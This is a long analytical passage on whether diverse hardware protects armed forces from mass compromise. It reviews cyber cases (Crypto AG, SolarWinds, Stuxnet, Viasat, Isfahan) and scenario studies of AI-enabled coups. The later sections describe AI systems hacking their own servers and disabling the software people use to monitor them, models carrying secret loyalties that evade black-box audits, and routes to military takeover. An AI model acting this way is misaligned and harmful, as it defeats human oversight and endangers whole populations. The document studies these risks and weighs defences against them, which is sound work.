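More than 120 countries bought from the company, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, put its share of the world market in the 1960s at more than 80 percent. They estimate that countries like the United States read about half of the Global South's secret traffic in the 1970s and 1980s. Dover and Aldrich note that the CIA and BND histories are self-congratulatory. But the two agencies disagreed about a good deal, which makes the points they agree on more credible.

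The Defense Science Board's trade-off between reach and precision hardly applied here, because the company knew who was buying each machine. It always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. The victims also paid for the foothold, the *F* in the earlier cost equation. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the CIA and the BND split the profits.

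This access let the United States monitor Iran's leaders during the 1979 hostage crisis and give Britain intelligence about Argentina's military during the Falklands War. *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (National Security Archive, 2020) reports that the South American governments behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, also used Crypto AG's machines without knowing who owned the company. Reading an army's messages is a great advantage in war, but it does not let the reader fire the army's weapons. Someone who can break a cipher could in principle also forge orders in it, which would be a step towards capture. No public evidence shows that the CIA or the BND did this, and one suspicious order could have ended an operation that was producing intelligence every day.

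The Soviet Union and China never became customers, because they suspected the company of having ties to the West. American spies still learned a great deal about them from other countries' messages about dealings with Moscow and Beijing. A well-protected armed force could likewise lose secrets through an ally with compromised radios. Dover and Aldrich list the Soviet Union among the states that eventually benefited from the operation, directly or indirectly, although they consider the Soviet role poorly understood.

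Suspicion alone did not make other customers leave. A biography of an American codebreaker hinted at the arrangement in 1977, and in the early 1980s the journalist James Bamford directly implicated the factory. Crypto AG dismissed this as rumour. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, who did not know that the machines were rigged and later accused the company publicly. The BND then decided the risk of exposure was too great. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, by which time strong encryption was available everywhere and the company mattered much less.

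The Swiss intelligence service knew from 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company and benefited from the arrangement, according to a parliamentary inquiry reported by SecurityWeek. The Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in 2019. A government buying military equipment could easily be in the same position, where some officials know about the problem but no one tells the people who sign the contracts.

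### SolarWinds and the 18,000 updates

SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program for monitoring the computers on a network. In 2019 attackers got into the company's systems, and in early 2020 they added a hidden function to Orion's updates. Customers began installing the altered versions as ordinary updates in March. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied responsibility.

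SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 of its roughly 33,000 Orion customers had installed an altered version of the software. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which is about 0.6 percent of the number of customers that installed the altered version. The true share may be lower, because the attackers must have reached some victims in other ways. A senior US official had said that about 30 percent of the campaign's known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

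The hidden function waited up to two weeks after installation and then reported which network it was in. The attackers used these reports to choose where to continue. Most of Orion's customers were probably of no interest to a foreign intelligence service. The attackers could also order the function to switch itself off permanently, and they apparently did this in networks they did not want. If they had skipped those networks only because they were short of staff, they would have had good reason to keep the footholds for later. Target choice therefore probably explains most of the gap between 18,000 and about 100.

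Operator time would have limited the attackers if they had wanted many more victims. In each network they chose, people had to learn how it was organised, obtain more accounts and look for useful documents. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. If 1,000 engineers had worked on about 100 victims, that would be ten per victim, and exploiting 18,000 organisations in the same way would have taken 180,000. This overstates the number needed, because many of the engineers would have been building the foothold, and people can work on one victim after another. Still, probably no intelligence service could have exploited all 18,000 by hand in the months available. AI models that can do part of this work would let the same number of operators exploit more victims.

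Each additional victim also increases the risk of discovery. If each exploited organisation has a 1 percent chance of noticing the intruder, the chance that at least one of 100 victims notices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 1,000 victims, it is almost certain. The attackers seem to have considered this risk. Microsoft found that they prepared different tools for each machine, so that finding one set would not reveal the others. They also removed their code from SolarWinds's systems in June 2020, six months before anyone outside noticed it.

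One victim's discovery eventually exposed the attackers everywhere. In December 2020 the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools and traced it to a backdoor in the Orion software. FireEye, Microsoft and others then took control of the internet address that the backdoor contacted and used it to switch off many copies of the backdoor. An attacker who controlled many weapons through a single point of access would run the same risk.

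The known result was access to emails and documents. Orion had extensive rights over the networks it monitored, so the attackers could probably have disrupted many of them, but doing so would have ended the spying. The US armed forces were SolarWinds customers, but the Pentagon said it had found no evidence that its networks were compromised. No public account describes the attackers reaching a weapon.

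### Stuxnet outside Natanz

Stuxnet was a self-spreading program that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. Press investigations attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. It spread between Windows computers on USB sticks and local networks, starting from a few Iranian companies that did industrial work. The security company Symantec estimated in September 2010 that it had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent of the infected computers were in Iran.

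Natanz is the only place where Stuxnet is known to have done physical damage. The program searched for Siemens industrial controllers connected to particular kinds of motor drive running at unusually high speeds. Where it did not find them, it spread further but did not interfere with the machinery. At Natanz it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

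This was full capture, because the controllers executed the attackers' commands while their owners believed everything was normal. The attackers used this control only to wear out machines, but a captured controller can also be used without breaking anything.

Building the payload required a great deal of knowledge about one plant. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type and that the United States had studied similar machines, some of them from Libya. Once the payload worked, it could be reused on group after group of centrifuges, because the plant had installed thousands in the same arrangement. Attacking a reactor or a refinery would have required a different payload, even if the attackers had got in through the same Windows flaws.

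Stuxnet, which infected 100,000 computers but damaged one plant, is the best-known evidence that wide access can have a narrow effect. But the attackers kept the effect narrow on purpose, by including checks to avoid damage elsewhere and a date after which the program would stop spreading. With a cruder program that spread as far, they could have erased the data on all 100,000 computers without knowing anything about centrifuges. Stuxnet is therefore strong evidence about the work that capture takes, but weak evidence about how far denial could have spread.

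Stuxnet's wide spread also hurt the attackers. A security company in Belarus found the program in June 2010 after a customer in Iran complained that a computer kept restarting. Microsoft then repaired the flaws it exploited, and within months researchers around the world were publishing descriptions of the payload. Stuxnet reached Natanz even though the site had no direct internet connection, but the attackers had to put most of their instructions into the program in advance. To coordinate twenty different weapons in a changing battle, they would have needed a way to send new instructions.

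### Viasat's satellite modems

On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe stopped working within hours. The modems used KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat, the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network used to manage the modems. They then sent ordinary management commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. Nobody had planted anything in the modems at the factory. Western governments blamed Russia that May.

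The attackers hardly needed a separate payload for each victim, because the modems were similar and already accepted commands from the management network. An attacker who had compromised that network's supplier could have done much the same. The modems were technically executing the attackers' commands, but those commands disabled them, so the result was denial.

The damage was confined to equipment under shared management. Viasat said that the attack did not affect its aviation customers or the government users it managed directly, although they used the same satellite. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, but they kept producing electricity because they could run automatically.

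The effect on Ukrainian forces is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a "really huge loss in communications" at the beginning of the war. Later that year he said people had misunderstood the remark and that the armed forces used the modems mainly as a backup for land lines. Ukraine had reasons to play down a Russian success, but the later statement is more specific and fits the fact that Ukrainian commanders continued to direct the defence of Kyiv.

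Replacing compromised equipment quickly can limit the damage from one attack but create a larger chokepoint for the next. The first terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, reached Ukraine four days after the attack on Viasat, and Viasat sent out nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. Ukrainian forces then came to depend on Starlink far more than they had on Viasat. When an accidental fault stopped Starlink for about two and a half hours in July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was down along the entire front.

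### The claims about Isfahan

The fifth case would be the most relevant to this question if the reports are true, because equipment from several makers reportedly failed at once during a military attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April. On 14 April, Iran's Fars News Agency reported that a "significant" amount of American-made communications equipment had stopped working during a US attack in Isfahan Province. Arab Times' *Iran Says U.S.-Made Network Devices Failed Simultaneously During Attack* (2026), a story from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, names Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Other reports add MikroTik, a Latvian company. The devices restarted or dropped offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*.

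Citing unspecified field observations, Fars argued that the failures were sabotage because they happened at the same time as the attack, when Iran had no connection to the global internet through which an outsider could have interfered. Fars did not say which attack it meant. A photograph with the report showed the wreckage of an American aircraft from a mission earlier in April, reportedly an attempt to rescue a downed pilot. Fars promised that Iranian laboratories would soon publish technical evidence, including proof that the manufacturers had worked with the United States and Israel. None had appeared by the end of the month, according to Gadget Review's *Iran Claims US Hijacked Enterprise Routers During Airstrikes* (2026), and the laboratories do not seem to have published any since.

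The argument from isolation is weaker than it looks. Thubron points out in *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* that Iran was not completely offline, because the authorities still gave selected groups limited access. An attacker could also have acted from inside the country. The blackout also makes it almost impossible for outsiders to check Iran's claim.

Several explanations are possible:

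- *A backdoor from the factory.* Iranian media suggested that hidden code had responded to a satellite signal or a preset time. A preset time makes little sense if the attack was a rescue, since nobody could have known months earlier when a pilot would need one. Ordinary routers also cannot receive satellite signals, so some other device would have had to pass the signal on.
- *Devices that somebody had taken over earlier.* Attackers often exploit accidental flaws to build a botnet, a group of machines that secretly obey them. A known flaw in Cisco equipment let attackers disable 3,500 switches in Iran in 2018, as part of an attack on about 200,000 worldwide, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Hit by Global Cyber Attack That Left US Flag on Screens* (2018). Cisco had already offered a repair that some firms had not installed.
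- *Harmful traffic from inside the network.* The Saudi newspaper Okaz mentions this among the theories in Chinese media. It would require an agent or a compromised machine in Iran, but no backdoor.
- *Ordinary failure under stress.* MikroTik routers may simply restart when they are overloaded, as benjojo (2026) notes in a sceptical social-media post. A power cut would restart unprotected equipment from every maker.

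A separate backdoor in each company's products seems the least likely of these. An attacker would have needed up to four backdoors that all stayed hidden and then worked on the same day. In general, the more manufacturers a simultaneous failure involves, the more reason there is to look for a cause outside the equipment, such as the power supply, the traffic or a person with access to the network. The failure could also have come from a hidden component that all four companies used, as the flaws in seven operating systems came from IPnet, but nobody has named such a component.

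The suspicion has precedents. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that NSA intercepted Cisco routers in transit and added surveillance implants. Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls in 2015 that could let an outsider get in and decrypt traffic, and Fortinet admitted in 2016 that some older products contained a fixed password. These cases show that network equipment can contain a hidden way in, but they provide no evidence about the devices in Isfahan. The interceptions count against one part of the Iranian claim, since Cisco did not cooperate with NSA and later sent equipment to decoy addresses to make interception harder.

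American officials have confirmed cyber operations against Iran but have not addressed Isfahan. Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, leaving Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". He was describing the first days of the war and did not explain how this was done. His claim seems too strong, because Iran responded with waves of missiles and drones.

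China's state media and its national computer virus centre repeated the Iranian allegations but added no independent evidence. According to SC Media's *Iran alleges US cyberattacks; China amplifies claims*, the allegations fit Beijing's portrayal of the United States as the real aggressor in cyberspace. Isfahan is at most a possible case of denial with an unknown cause.

### The five cases compared

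| Case | What the victims shared | Reach | Result | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | One maker's cipher machines | More than 120 customer countries, some with secure versions | Access | Some states never bought from it; better encryption later replaced it |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Updates to one monitoring program | Up to 18,000 organisations; about 100 exploited | Access | The attackers' choice of targets, their time and the risk of discovery |
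| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | Windows and Siemens controllers | About 100,000 computers; one plant damaged | Capture of centrifuge controllers, used for sabotage | The payload fitted one arrangement of machines |
| Viasat, 2022 | One management network | Tens of thousands of modems | Denial | Separate management of other users; land lines and Starlink |
| Isfahan, 2026 (unverified) | Possibly only the network or its power supply | Undisclosed | Denial, if the reports are true | Unknown |

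### Capture of many machines of one kind

None of the five compromises gave attackers coordinated command of many kinds of weapon. But attackers have sometimes achieved more than access or denial. Stuxnet captured its target, and attackers have since captured much larger numbers of machines in separate places.

On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers in French shops. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports more than 700 affected locations, with fires, damaged equipment and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Many devices also obeyed an attacker's command in 2024, when pagers that Israel had filled with explosives blew up across Lebanon, but the pagers were a single tampered product line.

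In the centrifuge, refrigerator and pager cases, one payload worked on many nearly identical machines, as the cost equation predicts for identical targets. This supports the case for diversity but also narrows it, because an armed force with fifty platforms could still have thousands of units of one drone or one radio. The variety of its other equipment would not stop an attacker from capturing all of those units together. If that drone did most of the fighting, the attacker might not need to compromise anything else.

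Five cases are also too few to establish that wider capture is impossible. If one in three such compromises could have led to command over many kinds of weapon, the chance of seeing none in five would still be (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent. Even this calculation treats all five cases as attempts to gain such command, and none of the attackers is known to have tried. The CIA and the Russian intelligence service wanted information, the makers of Stuxnet wanted to slow one nuclear programme, and the attackers of Viasat wanted to interrupt communications. The record therefore mostly reflects what attackers have wanted so far.

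The lack of known cases may still be evidence that such attacks are difficult, because attackers tend to want what they think they can get. Since 2022 Russia has fought a long war against Ukraine, and the United States and Israel have fought Iran. Each had a strong motive to turn the enemy's weapons against their owners, but nobody has publicly reported this happening across several types of weapon. This is better evidence than the lack of reports from the quiet years before, although a state might save its best footholds for a war with a more dangerous opponent.

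In both wars, denial also failed to stop the other side. Ukraine had land lines and then Starlink, and Iran could still launch missiles. Both defenders benefited more from having alternatives than from any difference in the design of their weapons.

### Operations that nobody has discovered

Researchers can only study compromises that somebody has found, admitted or used openly. The CIA kept reading messages through Crypto AG for more than forty years after the purchase. Within the US State Department, only the Secretary of State was cleared to know how the operation worked. Dover and Aldrich think the public knows about it only because agencies from several countries took part, so more people knew about it. In 1999 proud American and German veterans met in Berlin, and some of them decided to have a history written. A similar operation by one country, with fewer and less proud participants,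 might never become public.

Access, denial and capture are not equally easy to hide. An attacker can use access every day without the victim noticing, so some operations of this kind are probably running now. Denial is visible as soon as it happens, but the victim may mistake it for a fault, and an armed force has good reason to keep quiet about it. Capture of many weapons would be hard to hide once they began to act on false orders. An attacker with that capability would probably keep it unused until a war made it worth losing, and until then the compromised weapons would look the same as uncompromised ones.

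Failed attempts are hidden too. An intelligence service that spent years on payloads for ten different weapons and got only two to work would have no reason to announce it. If there have been many such failures, the public record makes capture look easier than it is, because it includes Stuxnet but not the failures. Working payloads that nobody has used would have the opposite effect. There is no good way to tell from public cases which error is larger.

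## Scenario studies of AI seizing military systems

Nobody is publicly known to have taken control of many kinds of weapon at once, so people who think it could happen argue from scenarios. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed ones in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They ask how one person or a small group could take over a country using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber attack.

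### Four routes to a coup

The study describes four ways to carry out a coup with autonomous weapons:

- *Command.* The weapons openly obey one person, such as a head of state, who orders a coup.
- *Secret loyalty.* The AI in the weapons serves someone outside the chain of command, and the armed forces do not know.
- *Hacking.* An attacker breaks into the weapons, then takes over some and disables others.
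- *A new force.* Somebody uses AI to design and build an army quickly and in secret.

Varied hardware directly hinders only hacking. Weapons with no parts in common will still follow one leader if their makers designed them to, and someone who builds a new army doesn't need to capture the old one. Secret loyalty is an intermediate case, because one AI model can run on very different machines.

### Hacking many systems at once

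Forethought gives two reasons an attacker could hack enough systems at once, though it grants that this may seem implausible. One is that an actor far ahead of everyone else in cyber capability might find flaws in many different systems at the same time. Such a lead could open up quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. In that case, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have a huge advantage.

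This argument depends on the lead, because defenders with equally good AI could find the same flaws and repair them first. No company is publicly known to have such a lead in late 2026, and in July even downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. But if Davidson is right about the pace, a gap of months could matter much more later.

The other reason is that the weapons may share flaws. If one AI project is much better at military research than the rest, its systems might design most autonomous weapons and, in a rush, reuse the same software and techniques. A few flaws could then compromise most of the force. In the earlier cost equation, this reduces *M*, the number of separate footholds. Forethought adds in a note that the designing AI could also plant shared flaws on purpose. It says this might be easier than hiding a loyalty in the weapons if the armed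 forces inspected finished weapons more closely than they inspected the AI that designed them.

The evidence for these two points is thin. The study cites the Defense Science Board's report and GAO's 2018 review to show that today's forces are vulnerable, but both are better evidence about individual weapons than about attacks on many at once. The claim about shared flaws is a prediction, although the later experiments in which AI-written programs failed on the same inputs give it some support.

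The study also includes little about the work of writing payloads. Capturing some platforms and disabling the rest would reduce that work considerably. In the earlier toy numbers, capturing twenty platforms through a shared foothold takes 150 person-years, while capturing two and disabling the other 18 would take 50 + 2 × 5 + 18 × 0.5, or 69. Autonomy might reduce the work further, because an attacker may need only a convincing false order to capture a machine that can carry out general orders.

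Forethought concludes that military systems in 2025 were not autonomous enough or widely deployed enough for hacking them to enable a coup. That still seems right in late 2026, when most military AI helps people process information.

### Shulman's automated army

In an earlier scenario, described in the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman treats the AI systems themselves as the attackers. The decisive step comes long before any military action, when AI systems hack the servers they run on and disable the software that people use to monitor and correct them. Everything still looks fine, so people keep building. Because rival countries distrust each other, they authorise automated factories and then automated armies, which the AI systems have designed to be vulnerable from the start. The takeover may then consist of an army not obeying its government's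 order.

The variety of existing weapons would be little protection here. The AI systems do not have to break into old platforms one by one, since in Shulman's account the new force dwarfs anything under direct human control. Variety among the AI systems that design the new force could help, but Shulman assumes they are all already working together.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI full access to all the robots. Shulman replied that people would load the safeguards from computers the AI systems already controlled. Patel then supported this point with an example from Unix, an operating system that Ken Thompson helped create. In a 1984 lecture, Thompson described a compiler that hid a backdoor in a program it translated and in later versions of itself. Patel said Thompson had given himself access to all Unix machines, which is more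 than Thompson described in the lecture. The example still shows that a corrupted tool can pass a backdoor on to what people build with it.

Shulman also explained why such a conspiracy would be hard. The AI systems would have to keep producing work that people rate highly, including plans for suppressing an AI revolt, and training would reward any system that revealed the plot. No human conspiracy has faced that pressure. Shulman's estimate of the chance of a forcible AI takeover varied from day to day between one in five and one in four.

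### Diversity, secrecy and logistics as objections

No published sceptic seems to have developed the diversity argument against these scenarios. Davidson comes closest in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. He expects hundreds of specialised AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, interacting in complicated ways, rather than one general model directly controlling every drone and robot. A company that wanted to seize these systems would have to ensure, while its AI helped to design them all, that the same few people would ultimately control them. Contractors' staff or other AI systems might notice flaws in the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign interference.

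Davidson thought it might be really hard to keep many different systems under one person's control, and called this a reason for some hope about coups by AI companies. This is a better version of the diversity argument than a count of suppliers or chips, because it concerns the work of maintaining control. But Davidson raised it briefly and didn't claim to know the answer. The same interview also contains the main reply, which is that a coup may not require control of everything.

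These studies don't develop the argument that secrecy would limit capture either. Secret designs are a serious obstacle for an outsider, as the security tests suggested, but Forethought is most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, some of whom could ask for the designs.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) give the best statement of the logistics objection in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. A weapon that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before its supplies run out. They therefore compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. They use this point to argue that AI agents in computer networks are more dangerous because they don't need such supplies.

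Logistics limits a long war much more than a coup, which may be over in a day. An attacker with thousands of weapons might capture the supplies they need, or persuade the people who deliver those supplies that the new government is legitimate. If machines eventually did the supply work, which the Forethought study describes as possible, the attacker's access to supplies would depend on whether it controlled those machines.

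### How much of a force is enough

Past coups have succeeded with very few soldiers. Forethought cites 150 in Gabon and 60 in Dahomey in the 1960s, and only ten in Ghana in 1981. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson told AXRP that soldiers don't want to fight each other and would rather be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing it. If nobody objects, the coup succeeds. Davidson thinks a tenth of a force could succeed like this if the rest are unsure what their colleagues think, but that a third would lose to two thirds who knew they were united.

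The three examples are less encouraging for a plotter than they look, because they are all successes from small states and leave out the small groups that failed. In Gabon, French troops did not accept the coup as final and put the president back in office within days. Coups have also been rare in mature democracies.

It is also unclear whether autonomous weapons would hesitate as soldiers do. Their makers decide in advance how the weapons respond to conflicting orders. In Davidson's example, 10 percent of a force's AI systems are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent do nothing in a crisis. A rule that systems stop when orders are unclear would help the plotter, even though it seems a sensible safety measure.

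A toy example shows how much this rule matters. Suppose a force has ten equally strong groups of autonomous weapons, and an attacker has a 20 percent chance of taking over each design it targets, independent of the others.

| What the attacker needs | All ten groups share a design | Ten separate designs |
|---|---|---|
| One group, because the others stay passive | 20% | 89% |
| Six groups, because the others resist | 20% | 0.6% |

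Diversity makes a successful coup about thirty times less likely if the other groups resist, but more than four times as likely if they stay passive. This assumes that the attacker has the resources to try to capture every group, and that capturing any one of them is enough. In practice, much of an arsenal's variety is in ships, aircraft and missiles that would be little help in holding a capital.

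A coup plotter might not need to capture any weapons. Forethought suggests that if officers came to rely on one AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy recommend supporting the coup at the same time. This would create the shared belief that Singh describes, and differences between tanks and drones would not prevent it.

### Rival powers with separate arsenals

Seizing several rival countries is a different problem, because each army has its own commanders, who have no reason to accept an announcement broadcast from another country. The attacker has to capture, disable or win over each force. Suppose there are three rivals, each force uses a single design, and any given design has a 20 percent chance of being compromised. If all three use the same design, the attacker gets all of them 20 percent of the time. If each has its own design and the compromises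 are independent, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Differences between countries therefore make capturing all the forces less likely, even when each country's arsenal is uniform.

Rival states have more reason to build their military systems separately than two branches of one armed force do. Chatham House describes governments trying to become self-reliant in defence and AI, even where this costs more or means using less mature technology. Their arsenals may still share chips and software, but an attacker could not count on that.

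Both scenario studies describe ways around this obstacle. Forethought argues that very rapid AI progress might give one country dominance over the rest, so a coup there could eventually lead to control of the world. The attacker would have to capture only one country's arsenal and could then outbuild the other countries. Shulman suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems acting on their own could offer technology to countries that had fallen behind in exchange for factories and protection, then use cyber attacks to disable the countries that refused. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire, in which local allies made up most of the invading force.

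An attacker with allies does not need to capture the allies' weapons, and it may be enough to stop everyone else from using theirs. Separate arsenals would still make this harder, because the attacker might need a different attack for each country. But they would also give the attacker more governments to bargain with. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept a deal, and Shulman replied that each might fear another would accept first.

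### Secret loyalties

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a state, company or executive, without disclosing this to its users or auditors. A loyalty added before the armed forces receive the model is a supply-chain backdoor, but it does not depend on any particular chip.

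A model is essentially a large set of numbers, and it can run on any computer with enough memory and speed. Companies usually adapt a general model to particular jobs instead of training a new one for each. Shulman noted that a model for military equipment could be a smaller version of a general one, without the knowledge it doesn't need. A tank and a drone could therefore run models descended from the same original, even if their chips, makers and operating systems differ. In Forethought's scenario, an AI project's leader makes one generation of models loyal and has it pass the loyalty on to the next, until descendants of those models reach the armed forces.

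Contractors might use the loyal model to design weapons because they could not compete otherwise, and it could put ordinary backdoors into the software without running on the weapons itself. That would give it access to many platforms, but it would still need a way to use each backdoor. A loyal model that operates a weapon can already steer and aim it, so *v* in the cost equation, the attacker's work for each additional platform, could fall almost to zero. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that every platform needs its own payload, because the defender's engineers have already done most of the platform-specific work.

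No public experiment has come close to this. The research agenda distinguishes narrow loyalties, in which the model takes a fixed action after a particular trigger, from broad ones, in which it uses its own judgement about when and how to help. Researchers have built narrow loyalties into small models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models detected few of these loyalties, even when told whom the model served, while checks of the training data worked reliably. Whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty is an open question.

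A loyalty would also have to survive the model's adaptation to many jobs. The agenda cites experiments in which hidden behaviour survived safety training, but turning a language model into a small flight controller would change it much more. Wide use also makes the loyalty more likely to be discovered. Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast that someone could test a stored copy of the model years later with a better method, and one positive result would cast doubt on every model derived from it.

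*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage because a secret loyalty favours a particular actor. Defenders can test whether a model treats one company or government differently from similar ones. For now, the likely effects are less severe than a coup. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* gives the examples of a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating its favoured actor and an agent that refuses to carry out a strike.

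### Several AI suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous weapons from enough suppliers that no single one could enable a coup by corrupting its products. The suppliers must also rely on different AI projects, since a dozen manufacturers using the same AI would still share a single point of failure. In line with part of this advice, the Pentagon's technology chief said in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) that the department would not depend on one AI company again, although the reason was its dispute with Anthropic and not the risk of a coup.

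How the armed forces combine the suppliers matters. They could have each of two companies supply the models for half of the weapons, or they could put both companies' models on every weapon, as Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast, so that one controls the weapon and the other can shut it down. Suppose again that an attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of corrupting each company, and that an uncorrupted second model always stops a rogue weapon.

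| Arrangement | Attacker captures at least half | Attacker captures everything | Attacker can disable everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half of the weapons each | 36% | 4% | 4% |
| Both models on every weapon | 4% | 4% | 36% |

Splitting the force between two companies' models makes total capture much less likely but makes losing half of it more likely. That is a poor trade if the other half would stay passive. Putting both models on every weapon protects best against capture, but either company could then stop the whole force. An armed force might prefer this arrangement if it worries more about a coup than a foreign attack.

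These figures also assume that the corruption of one company is independent of the corruption of the other. If their outcomes were always the same in half of cases and independent in the rest, the chance of corrupting both would rise from 4 to 12 percent. Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes, so one deception might fool both the model in control and the one meant to stop it. Forethought warns that a company far ahead of its rivals might hack them and make their models loyal to itself. The tools for checking the models can have the same weakness, which is why *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to get those tools from independent sources.

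Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it can also remove a check on the government. A company that sells the only suitable model can refuse to let anyone use it for unlawful purposes. An analysis from Fudan University points out that by clearing eight firms for classified networks, the Pentagon has weakened any one firm's ability to enforce its own limits. Davidson likewise expects competing companies to have little bargaining power if a president demands models without safeguards. The government may also not look for loyalties to the executive branch, because, as the Foundation for American Innovation argues, that branch has every reason to search for loyalties to companies or foreign states but no such reason to search for loyalties to itself.

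Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that competition would also tempt companies within months of each other to take more risks with safety, because each would expect a rival to take them anyway. A single national project would avoid that race but would bring back the single point of failure. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than the present situation, in which companies face few constraints, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

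### Divided command and off-switches

Divided command addresses the case in which every weapon lawfully obeys the same person. Forethought describes two versions. In the first, junior officers would each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would have to persuade many people, as generals do now. In the second, a large group of weapons could act together only after several people had approved the order. Bigger changes of objective would require more approvals, and possibly a court could veto unlawful orders.

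Neither version would stop an attacker who bypasses the commanders by hacking the weapons or planting a loyalty in them. Approvals also take time, and one reason to automate weapons is to respond faster than people can. An enemy could stop a large group from acting by cutting off the people who must approve its orders. The study accepts that overcautious rules would be expensive, and that a leader seeking more power could cite the expense as a reason to remove them.

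Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons have, as a last resort, a remote off-switch under human control that works through fixed instructions rather than the AI's judgement. This could stop a coup by disloyal weapons. But if every weapon had the same switch, an attacker who gained control of it could disable the whole force without knowing anything else about the weapons. Separate switches for different groups of weapons would limit that damage but would also slow the response to a real coup.
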